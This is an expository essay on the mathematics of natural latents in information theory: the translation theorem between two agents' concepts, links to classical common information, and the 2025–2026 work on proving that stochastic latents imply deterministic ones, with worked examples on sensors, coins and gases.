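To check the theorem on the sensors, let Λ be the state of the room and Λ′ the left reading. The mediation error is zero, and the left reading determines itself. The two readings disagree 18% of the time, so the right one leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the left one, and the bound is 0.680 bits. The true value of H(Λ′ | Λ) is 0.469 bits, because the left sensor is wrong 10% of the time.

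### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

Suppose Λ is a natural latent. Because Λ is a redund, every other mediator determines it. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that any variable that fully explains the dependence between the observables must contain at least the information in Λ. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every other redund. It is therefore the largest redund, and contains all the information that could be obtained from each observable separately.

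In 2022, Wentworth defined the minimal latent as the smallest mediator, so checking a candidate meant comparing it with every other possible latent. Redundancy is much easier to check because it involves only the candidate and the observables.

If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other. They are the same variable up to relabelling, like temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, if every error is at most 0.01 bits, either latent leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other. Under the definition used here, a natural latent also cannot contain irrelevant information. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. This latent is not natural here because no number of coin flips determines the rainfall, though it would still count as natural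 under the stochastic definition.

### Translating between Alice and Bob

Wentworth and Lorell developed this theory to answer Quine's problem. Alice uses a latent Λ_A and Bob a latent Λ_B. The translation theorem has three premises:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions: P(X1, X2) is the same in both models.
- They divide what they observe into the same two observables, X1 and X2.
- Both latents mediate: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ_A in Alice's model, and independent given Λ_B in Bob's.

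Under these premises, Alice can be certain that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

To prove this, we first have to put both latents into one probability distribution. For this purpose, Alice's latent is just a rule that gives the probability of each value of Λ_A once X1 and X2 are known. Bob expects the same observables as Alice does, so we can apply her rule to the observables in his model. (*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an alternative for anyone who finds such a joint distribution suspect. Almost the same derivation works with particular strings of data in place of random variables, measuring information by the length of the shortest program that prints a string.)

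Suppose Λ_A is a natural latent, and therefore a redund. Bob's latent, Λ_B, is a mediator, and every mediator determines every redund, so Λ_A is a function of Λ_B.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. It covers every latent that the premises allow Bob to use, including X1, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. If Bob's latent is X1, the guarantee implies that Λ_A is a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Λ_A must be a function of X2 as well. Since each observable alone determines Λ_A, Λ_A is a redund. We assumed that it also mediates, so it is a natural latent.

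Both directions also hold approximately when there are small errors. If every permitted choice of Bob's latent leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, both of her latent's redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most ε and Bob's latent mediates exactly, his latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about hers.

The theorem is useful because Alice can verify her side of it without knowing anything about how Bob thinks. She only has to check whether each observable in her own model determines her latent.

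The proof that redundancy is necessary depends on allowing Bob to use strange explanations. For example, he could explain the right sensor's reading as "whatever the left sensor reported", which satisfies the premises but which most people wouldn't consider a good theory of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that redundancy is necessary in the absence of further constraints. If we had reason to expect Bob to prefer compact or symmetrical explanations, Alice might be able to translate concepts that are not natural latents.

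### How much the premises assume

To make the same predictions, Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, not just make the same best guess. If Alice expects the two sensors to agree 82% of the time and Bob expects 80%, the premise fails. But they may disagree about everything other than X1 and X2.

This matters when one agent is a better predictor than the other. In the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader reasoned that if a superintelligence is not much better than people at modelling some part of the world, some of its concepts for that part must correspond roughly to human ones. The reply was that this is correct if the theorems hold under approximate agreement, but they do not always. People and machines normally agree only approximately, so this is a serious gap in the version based on probabilities. A version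 based on program lengths is more robust.

The theorem assumes that both agents divide the world into the same parts, X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these as regions separated in space or time, though the proof does not require this. Critics doubt that very different minds would divide the world the same way.

The premise that both latents mediate is a condition on each agent's own model. It rules out agents who notice a correlation and leave it unexplained. In the extreme case where Bob's only latent is a constant, his mediation error is all of I(X1; X2), and the bound allows him to know nothing about Alice's concept. If Bob explains nearly all of the correlation, the bound loosens only slightly, because his mediation error is added to it.

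Even when all its premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. That function might be very hard to compute, so the encryption objection to Wentworth's earlier definitions still applies.

Translation may also work in only one direction, because Bob's latent can contain information that Alice's does not, such as every detail of X1. For each latent to be a function of the other, Bob's has to be natural too.

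Wentworth and Lorell suggest several uses for the theorem. Two agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach their words to those latents. A scientist could use the theorem to check whether a concept will outlast the current theory. If a later theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and introduces variables that explain all the interactions between them, those variables determine any natural latent over the two parts. This is one possible explanation of how general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

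They also suggest why many kinds of mind might use natural latents. A system with limited bandwidth that predicts one thing from another would tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system whose reasoning must not depend on any single input would tend to track the largest redund. Both arguments are plausible but unproven. Bob could satisfy every premise by memorising all of X1 and still never compute Alice's concept from it.

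### When an exact natural latent exists

If a natural latent satisfies both conditions perfectly, redundancy means that some feature f1(X1) equals some feature f2(X2) with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given the features' shared value. Conversely, any shared feature with both properties is a natural latent, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint.

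For example, suppose X1 and X2 each take a value from 1 to 4. Either both lie in {1, 2} or both lie in {3, 4}, with equal probability, and they are otherwise independent. Each cell of the table gives the probability of a pair of values.

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

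The natural latent is the block label, "low" or "high", which can be determined from either observable alone. Within the low block, each observable is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and each of the four pairs has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, so the observables are independent there. The same holds in the high block. The label carries 1 bit, equal to the mutual information between X1 and X2. The remaining bit in each observable is independent of the other observable.

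Suppose Alice uses low and high as her latent, while Bob uses X1 as his and expects X2 to be drawn from the same pair of numbers as X1. Bob has no word for the low and high blocks, but his latent determines Alice's.

A mechanical test can determine whether any finite table has an exact natural latent. The essay *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes the first half of the test, which is to write the values of X1 in one column and the values of X2 in another, then draw a line between any two that can occur together. A redund must have the same value at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout each connected group, so the name of the group is the largest redund. The second half is to check whether X1 and X2 are independent within each group. If they are independent in every group, the name of the group is an exact natural latent; otherwise, none exists.

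For example, suppose we keep the two blocks but make X1 and X2 equal 90% of the time. The groups stay the same, and the block label is still the largest redund. But within a block the observables now share 0.531 bits that the label doesn't explain, so there is no exact natural latent.

### Coins, gases and dice

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Carol believes that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the two medians will almost certainly agree.

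Let X1 and X2 be the two batches and Λ the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which that batch determines exactly. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, which Wentworth and Lorell computed by summing over all possible numbers of heads in the two batches. As a quick check, they note that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are substantially uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 6%, and in those cases the uncertainty is close to 1 bit.

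The theorem is stated with a single redundancy error, here 0.058 bits, which is counted twice, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch has no error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the bound holds without being very loose.

Carol's median is a redund but not a natural latent, because the batches still share a lot of information when you know only that heads won both times. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second probably had close to 900.

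A gas comes much closer to having a natural latent. Take two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium, each tiny but containing a vast number of molecules. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so redundancy nearly holds. Collisions scramble everything else, so the detailed states of the two chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. If the pressure is unknown too, the natural latent is the pair of temperature and pressure.

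In the gas example, suppose Bob doesn't know about temperature and explains the link between the chunks by tracking every molecule between them. By the theorem, his enormous latent must still determine the temperature to a very good approximation. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a redund, so the temperature determines it.

The same reasoning covers any process in which only some things last. If, after T steps of a Markov chain, part of the state is almost certainly unchanged and the rest no longer depends on where it started, the unchanged part is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states. These unchanged parts are the conserved quantities of the telephone theorem, but here T is finite.

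A die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times, is a harder case. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it. But Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bound grows with the number of observables, so it is poor if each roll counts as a separate observable. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the other 500 as X2. Each group needs many rolls. Two single flips of a biased coin, for instance, have no good natural latent, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

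In their earlier version of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell explain why the observed frequencies cannot replace the unobservable bias when each roll is a separate observable. If you know the exact frequencies and 999 of the 1,000 rolls, you can work out the remaining roll by counting outcomes. The rolls are therefore not independent given the frequencies, and mediation fails. The bias works better because it is slightly uncertain, and its last digits contain no record of individual rolls.

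Another essay from 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, finds a limit to how closely the bias can approximate a natural latent. Suppose Alice sees one long run and Bob another of the same length. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate of the bias. This is a gain of ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however long the runs are. So for a coin, which has one unknown number, Bob's run always contains about half a bit of information about the bias that Alice's lacks. A six-sided die has five unknown numbers, so the shortfall is about 2.5 bits.

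This is the redundancy error under the stochastic definition. The error is even larger under the deterministic definition, because the exact bias has infinitely many digits and no finite run determines them all. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one run, but the runs then share some information that the rounded value doesn't capture.

The objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds. Two batches of 500 coin flips share roughly 3.4 bits, and this grows by half a bit each time both batches double in length. The error stays the same as the shared information grows, so with enough data the bias accounts for nearly all of that information. Similarly, a chunk of the gas with 10²⁰ molecules fixes the temperature to about one part in ten billion, and estimates from different chunks differ only in the digits beyond that.

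### The link to common information

In the 1970s, long before Wentworth and Lorell's work, information theorists defined what two variables share in two different ways. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives both definitions.

In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of X1 and X2 as the largest possible entropy of f(X1), where f and g are functions such that f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, this is the entropy of the largest exact redund. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes its practical meaning as the number of identical bits per observation that two people can extract if one sees only X1 and the other only X2.

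Aaron Wyner's definition followed in 1975. He defined the common information of X1 and X2 as the smallest possible value of I(W; X1, X2) over all exact mediators W, meaning variables that make X1 and X2 conditionally independent given W.

Mutual information always lies between the two. If both observables determine f(X1), they share at least its entropy, so the Gács-Körner value cannot exceed I(X1; X2). And since everything the observables share must go through W, I(X1; X2) cannot exceed Wyner's value. Here are all three quantities, in bits, for some of the examples:

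| | Gács-Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-block table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two temperature sensors | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Two-block table with 1% noise | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |

For the sensors, every combination of readings is possible, so no feature of one always matches a feature of the other, and the Gács-Körner value is zero. Wyner worked out the best mediator for a pair of bits like this. According to the formula in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), it is a fair bit that each reading copies with a certain error rate. If the readings disagree 18% of the time, that rate is 10%, so the state of the room is exactly Wyner's best mediator. As is usual for a mediator, it contains more information about the readings (0.742 bits) than they share with each other (0.320 bits).

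The three quantities are equal if and only if an exact natural latent exists. One direction has a short proof. If Λ is a natural latent, it is a redund, so the Gács-Körner value is at least H(Λ). It is also a mediator, so Wyner's value is at most H(Λ). Since the Gács-Körner value is the smallest of the three and Wyner's is the largest, all three must equal H(Λ).

For the converse, let U be the largest exact redund. Since each observable determines U, the chain rule gives I(X1; X2) = H(U) + I(X1; X2 | U). If the Gács-Körner value H(U) equals the mutual information, the last term is zero, so U is also a mediator and therefore a natural latent. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) proves that the same conclusion follows if Wyner's value equals the mutual information.

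So the exact natural latent was already present in the information theory of the 1970s. Wentworth and Lorell connected it to the question of what one agent can know about another agent's concepts, and proved a version that tolerates errors. The last row of the table shows why the tolerance is essential. It changes the two-block example by redrawing X2 at random from all four values 1% of the time. Every combination is now possible, so the Gács-Körner value falls from 1 bit to zero and the exact natural latent disappears, even though the observables still share 0.955 bits. The block label of X1 is still an excellent approximate natural latent, because it mediates perfectly, X1 determines it, and X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. Any other exact mediator must therefore determine the label to within 0.045 bits.

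## Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents almost never occur, because they require some combinations of values to be strictly impossible. The 1% noise added to the two-block table made every combination possible, and a distribution chosen at random has no impossible combinations. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* calls exact shared variables "measure-zero objects". Similarly, unless two normally distributed quantities are perfectly correlated, no non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other.

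In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell leave open whether a small redundancy error implies that some function of the observable gives the latent's value with high probability. It does, because if h bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is right with probability at least 2^−h. In the noisy table, X2 leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the block of X1, so the best guess must be right at least 96.9% of the time, and it is actually right 99.5% of the time. However, a high probability of guessing correctly does not imply a small redundancy error. A guess that is right 99.9% of the time still leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty if each failure leaves a million bits unknown.

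### Stochastic and deterministic latents

For many useful concepts, the observables don't fully determine the value. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of a cold room in which the mirror fogs up and people get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the skin from the mirror. After seeing the mirror, you can learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but you still don't know the temperature exactly.

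A stochastic natural latent is one for which these three errors are small:

- I(X1; X2 | Λ), the mediation error
- I(Λ; X1 | X2), what X1 adds about the latent once you know X2
- I(Λ; X2 | X1), what X2 adds once you know X1

For a deterministic natural latent, H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) replace the last two. The two kinds of redundancy error are related by

H(Λ | X1) = I(Λ; X2 | X1) + H(Λ | X1, X2)

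The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after observing all the variables. It must be small for a deterministic natural latent but can be any size for a stochastic one. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic natural latent.

Suppose the temperature takes 16 equally likely values, and fog and goose pimples both appear only at the eight lowest. The exact temperature has no stochastic error, but observing the mirror leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about it. The coarser variable "cold enough for fog" has no error of either kind.

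The example works only if the two thresholds are nearly equal. If goose pimples appear at the nine lowest temperatures and fog at the eight lowest, each stochastic redundancy error is already about 0.28 bits. When the thresholds are far apart, the skin often gives information about the temperature that the mirror does not.

### Why translation works better with deterministic latents

If Alice's latent is the temperature plus a private coin toss, Bob cannot compute her latent from his own, however good his model is. At best, her latent gives him no new information about the observables. Even this can fail when every stochastic error is zero.

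Suppose X1 and X2 are two independent coin tosses. Alice's latent is a third toss, K, independent of both. Bob's latent records whether K matches X1. Neither latent alone reveals anything about the observables, so both satisfy all three stochastic conditions exactly. But anyone who knows both latents can work out X1. A one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, works the same way, with K as the key and Bob's latent as the encrypted message.

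The stochastic version of the theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the two agents' latents are independent given the observables. With that assumption, the steps used in the deterministic proof give

I(Λ_A; X1, X2 | Λ_B) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ_B) + I(Λ_A; X1 | X2) + I(Λ_A; X2 | X1)

Deterministic latents don't need the assumption. The observables nearly determine Alice's latent, so it has almost no remaining variation that could be linked to Bob's. The conclusion is also stronger, because her latent is nearly a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell say their earlier paper, based on stochastic latents, had an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. They had accepted it because they feared deterministic latents would cover too few real cases.

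### How small the errors can be

An identity in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* connects the three stochastic errors for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

Redundancy errors come from information in the latent beyond what the observables share, and from shared information that the latent leaves unexplained. In the example of the two temperature sensors, the room's state carries 0.742 bits of information about the readings, which share only 0.320 bits. The room's state mediates exactly, so its redundancy errors add up to the difference, 0.422 bits. A constant latent has a smaller total error, because its only error is the 0.320 bits of shared information it fails to explain. The sensors are so noisy that their readings share too little information for the room's state to be a good natural latent.

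For normally distributed observables, the essay works out exactly how far one error can fall at the expense of the others. Let ρ be the correlation between them, and suppose a latent may leave m bits of their shared information unexplained. Let r be the correlation at which two normal variables share exactly m bits, so that m = −½ log₂(1 − r²). The larger of the two redundancy errors is then at least

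½ log₂ [(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)]

When ρ = 0.9, the observables share 1.198 bits. A latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.463 bits. If the latent can leave 0.1 bits unexplained, this minimum falls to 0.241 bits. The best balance makes all three errors equal at 0.183 bits each, a value that rises to about 0.208 bits as the correlation approaches 1.

As with the coin's bias, these minimum errors matter little when the observables share a lot of information, but a fifth of a bit may be most of what weakly related observables share.

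### Tiny mixtures

The errors discussed so far concern one agent's latent, and the translation theorem still requires Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that if the two agents nearly agree, their natural latents do too. In June 2024 they found this false when KL divergence measures the agreement.

The counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a cable that carries a million bits at a time, with input X1 and output X2. Alice is almost sure that the cable works, so that X2 equals X1. She puts the chance that it is broken, in which case the output is random, at 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion. Bob is almost sure that the cable is broken and puts the chance that it works at 2^−50.

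The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million-bit message. Alice's natural latent is the whole message. It mediates exactly, and with probability 2^−50 the output leaves a million bits of uncertainty about it, which averages to about a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant, which also has an error of about a billionth of a bit. Each agent therefore has an almost perfect natural latent, yet the two latents differ by a million bits. With a longer cable and smaller doubts, both errors can be made arbitrarily small while the gap between the latents becomes exponentially larger than the divergence.

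Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that someone can decide between two theories of the brain after reading a short scientific paper, so it's reasonable for a little information to change their concepts completely. This reader also suspected that real minds would hold two hypotheses about the cable, each with its own latent, rather than compute a single latent for the mixture.

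These replies have some force. If the cable either always works or never does, Alice and Bob can settle their disagreement by using it once. When the first 100 bits come out as they went in, Bob's odds go from 2^50 to 1 against a working cable to 2^50 to 1 in favour. But before that test the agents have very different concepts, and the divergence between their predictions barely reflects this difference. A low KL divergence between a machine's predictions and ours is therefore not enough to conclude that it shares our concepts.

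Wentworth and Lorell considered three possible solutions: measuring agreement differently, defining naturalness relative to one true distribution of the environment, or accepting only latents that stay natural when beliefs change modestly. In July 2024 they made some progress on the third, using a latent made by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the cable example, Alice and Bob still disagree about which values this latent will take, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell proved a bound of this kind for any two distributions, but they called it "mediocre", and it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

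### From stochastic to deterministic: the first attempt

Deterministic latents make the theory cleaner, but concepts such as temperature are more naturally stochastic. The conflict would disappear if every system with a good stochastic natural latent also had a deterministic one that was nearly as good. For exact latents this is easy to prove. An exact stochastic natural latent can exist only if the joint values of the observables fall into blocks and the observables are independent within each block. The block's label is then an exact deterministic latent.

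In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, suggesting that the error should grow by a factor of about 2 or 3 at most. One approach is to round the stochastic latent, such as the bias of a coin. Rounding lowers the redundancy error but raises the mediation error, so the proof has to show that, for every distribution, some level of rounding keeps both errors small enough.

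After four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). It had three stages:

1. Replace the latent with a new one, drawn from the old latent's distribution given just one of the observables. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly.
2. Improve that latent until no error can fall any further without another one rising.
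3. Merge all the latent's values that imply the same distribution for one observable. The merged values form a deterministic latent.

In the cold room example, the last stage would merge the temperatures into two values, one for those at which the mirror fogs and one for all the others.

The first stage relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that the redraw multiplies the error by at most 9. The argument first diluted the latent by replacing it with an uninformative constant almost all the time. This shrinks all the errors in the same proportion, so it seemed enough to consider very small errors, for which KL divergence behaves like the square of an ordinary distance. The original and redrawn distributions were at most three steps of length √ε apart, so the distance between them was at most 3√ε and its square at most 9ε.

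Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof in October 2025, after spending about 20 hours working through it in the hope of improving the constant. KL divergence resembles a squared distance only when each outcome has nearly the same probability under both distributions. Dilution doesn't ensure this, because it can shrink the two probabilities without changing their ratio, for example from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.002 and 0.008.

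Gillen and Harwood also had an example in which resampling increased the error more than tenfold, and they soon had a family of examples in which the increase could be arbitrarily large. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen had suspected the same and spent a day looking for a bug. The examples refuted the claim about resampling but not the conjecture itself, and the translation theorem for deterministic latents had never used the failed step. Wentworth and Lorell were therefore too pessimistic when they now thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

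### Partial repairs

Lorell repaired the resampling step on 31 October 2025, using a different measure of error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* compares each of two distributions, U and V, with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is how much information a single sample gives about which of two distributions it came from, when the two are equally likely. Its square root is a true distance, so the argument about adding up short steps becomes valid. Suppose the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε_m. After the latent is redrawn from X1, one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)². If all three errors start at 0.01, the two that remain are at most 0.09. In general, neither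 can exceed five times the sum of the original errors.

One reader suggested why switching from KL divergence to Jensen–Shannon divergence helps. KL divergence averages over the true distribution, so it gives little weight to outcomes that are rare there. If the redraw makes those outcomes common, errors that KL divergence had barely counted become heavily weighted. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages over both distributions being compared.

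It also gives a more intuitive result for the cable. Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob expects it not to, so one use of the cable almost always shows whose distribution the result came from. The divergence between their distributions is therefore close to 1 bit, the maximum. The drawback is giving up KL divergence, which measures the extra bits needed when predicting with the wrong model. Another reader thought this made KL the right measure for a theory about how minds economise. Lorell was unsure whether to replace KL throughout the theory.

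*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) keeps the original measure and starts from two kinds of deterministic latent that always exist. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1; X2). A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X1 | X2), the uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known. Similarly, the only error of a copy of X2 is H(X2 | X1). Some deterministic latent therefore always has a total error no greater than the smallest of these three quantities. The conjecture would follow if Harwood and Gillen could show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum.

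A reader showed with an example that that plan cannot work for all distributions. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but all three quantities in the bound equal k bits.

For two binary observables that each take both values equally often, Harwood and Gillen came close to a complete proof. The hardest case is a pair that disagrees 11% of the time. The observables then share half a bit, and each leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so a constant latent and a copy of one observable both have a total error of half a bit. The best stochastic latent they found has a total error of 0.275 bits, smaller by a factor of 1.82. When the observables agree, this latent is more likely to take their shared value, and when they disagree, it takes either value with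 equal probability. Tens of hours of computer searches over other tables with two or three values per observable found no larger ratio. This was good evidence for small tables, but in larger ones their optimiser often got stuck on poor solutions.

### The theorem of August 2026

Lorell posted a proof of the conjecture in August 2026. AI systems helped to write it, in the proof language Lean. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. It states that there is a function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

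I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C × [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1)]

The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of Λ. The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables can take. A single Γ also works for every Λ, which is a stronger result than Lorell had set out to prove. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and Lorell's proof, slightly adapted, proved that version too.

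The theorem lets Alice replace a stochastic concept Λ with a deterministic concept Γ while adding only limited error. Since Γ is a function of the observables, the independence assumption holds automatically, and the stochastic version of the translation theorem applies. It shows that if Λ's errors are small enough, someone who knows Γ can learn little more about the observables from Λ.

How small the stochastic errors must be depends on the constant C. Lorell first proved the bound with C = 1771, and contributors have since lowered this to 698 and then to 96. Lorell expected the true value to be about 1.84, which kept appearing in his numerical tests, but a later example showed that it is at least 1.948. To guarantee a total deterministic error of at most 0.1 bits, the stochastic errors must add up to less than 0.00006 bits if C is 1771, and less than 0.001 bits if C is 96. A total of 0.05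 bits would be enough if C were 2.

With C = 96, the theorem is no help for two batches of 500 coin flips. If we treat the batches as roughly normal, the best stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.6 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 60 bits. But the batches share only 3.4 bits, so even a constant latent has a smaller error. The shared information grows by half a bit each time the batch size doubles, so the guarantee would be uninformative until each batch had more than 10^36 flips. If C were near 2, the theorem would be useful after a few dozen flips. The theorem settles the question in principle, but its practical value depends on reducing C.

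The proof does not provide a practical way to construct Γ either, and Lorell declined to put the argument into prose. A contributor has extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. The extended version covers latents that can be recovered from any single observable, latents that require all but one of the observables, and every case in between.

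### Why the errors have to be added together

The inequality compares sums of errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one if its other errors are small enough. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a constant multiple of Λ's. The AI system Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample.

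Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. Let Λ reveal X1 with probability λ and otherwise be blank. Writing h(q) for the entropy of an event with probability q, the errors of Λ are:

- I(X1; X2 | Λ) = (1 − λ) × I(X1; X2), because a blank explains nothing
- I(Λ; X1 | X2) = λ × h(q), because X2 leaves h(q) bits of uncertainty about X1
- I(Λ; X2 | X1) = 0, because X2 adds nothing once you know X1

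A deterministic latent Γ that mediates at least as well as Λ cannot be constant, since a constant leaves all of I(X1; X2) unexplained. The four pairs of values can be arranged in a square, with X1 giving the row and X2 the column. If Γ differs between two cells in the same row, X1 does not determine it there, which adds h(q)/2 to the total redundancy error. The same holds for X2 if Γ differs within a column. The four cells form a ring in which neighbors share a row or column, and dividing a ring into two or more groups separates at least two pairs of neighbors. The redundancy errors of Γ therefore add up to at least h(q), which is 1/λ times the total for Λ. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, no constant factor can bound the errors of Γ in terms of those of Λ.

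With the two temperature sensors, q is 0.18, and we can set λ to 0.01. The stochastic latent then has a mediation error of 0.317 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.007 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates equally well has redundancy errors of at least 0.680 bits, about a hundred times as much. But the stochastic latent's total error is 0.324 bits, slightly worse than the 0.320 bits of a constant latent.

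The stronger version fails because a stochastic latent can randomize how much it reveals, and so can reach any compromise between revealing nothing and revealing X1, while a deterministic latent must do one or the other. Allowing Γ even a small fixed amount of extra mediation error removes this counterexample, because a constant Γ becomes acceptable once λ is small enough.

### Is there always a largest redund?

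Natural latents have to mediate, and many systems have no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell hoped that the redundancy half of the theory would still work in those systems. In May 2025, they offered another $500 for a proof that any two observables have an approximately largest redund.

The problem uses the stochastic form of redundancy. A variable Γ is a redund with error ε if I(Γ; X1 | X2) and I(Γ; X2 | X1) are both at most ε. The largest redund, Ω, would have to be a redund itself, be nearly a function of the observables, and contain nearly everything that any such Γ reveals about them, so that I(X1, X2; Γ | Ω) is small for every Γ. Wentworth and Lorell wanted all the errors to be small multiples of ε. For exact redunds, the connected groups of values already give Ω. A proof of the approximate case would have implied the theorem that Lorell later proved by other means. Wentworth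 and Lorell also expected such a proof to lead to a new version of the telephone theorem and make natural latents easier to compute.

The conjecture is false in that form. In a counterexample by Grisha Pochuev, X1 is a string of n random bits, and X2 is a copy of X1, except that with probability ε the whole copy is erased. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε, so Ω must contain nearly all the bits. If Ω still contains them when X2 is blank, X2 lacks about n bits with probability ε, which gives an error of about nε. If Ω is blank whenever X2 is, then Ω depends on whether the erasure happened, which can't be determined from X1. That uncertainty is about 11ε when ε is 0.001 and 21ε when ε is one in a million, so no fixed multiple of ε is enough for every n and ε.

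A reader had earlier sketched a different counterexample, which rules out more. Let X1 be n random bits, and let X2 copy each one with an independent 0.1% chance of error. Any single bit of X1 is a redund with an error of only 0.011 bits, so Ω must again include nearly all of them. The sketch left a step unproved, but it can be proved with the chain rule. Because the pairs of bits are independent, Ω's redundancy errors on different pairs add up. If the total must stay below a fixed limit, the error allowed for a typical pair shrinks towards zero as n grows. Two bits that sometimes disagree have no exact redund, so when the allowed error is this small, Ω can contain almost no information about a typical pair, and it misses nearly all of some bits it must include. The same argument works for any copying error rate above zero. Therefore, no limit that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with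 it can hold for observables of every size.

A positive result would need a restriction on the observables, such as a limit on their size, or a different way of counting errors. The reader suggested both limiting the conjecture to variables with a sparse, hierarchical structure and allowing a redund more error if it contains more shared information. Under the second suggestion, all of X1 in the example with 0.1% copying errors would be as good a redund as any one of its bits, since X2 leaves 1.1% of the information undetermined in both cases.

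## Does the choice of variables or observer decide the abstraction?

Every theorem about natural latents starts from a given list of observables. The mathematics doesn't determine how to choose that list, and a different list for the same system can have a different natural latent, or only a trivial one.

### Positions or centre of mass

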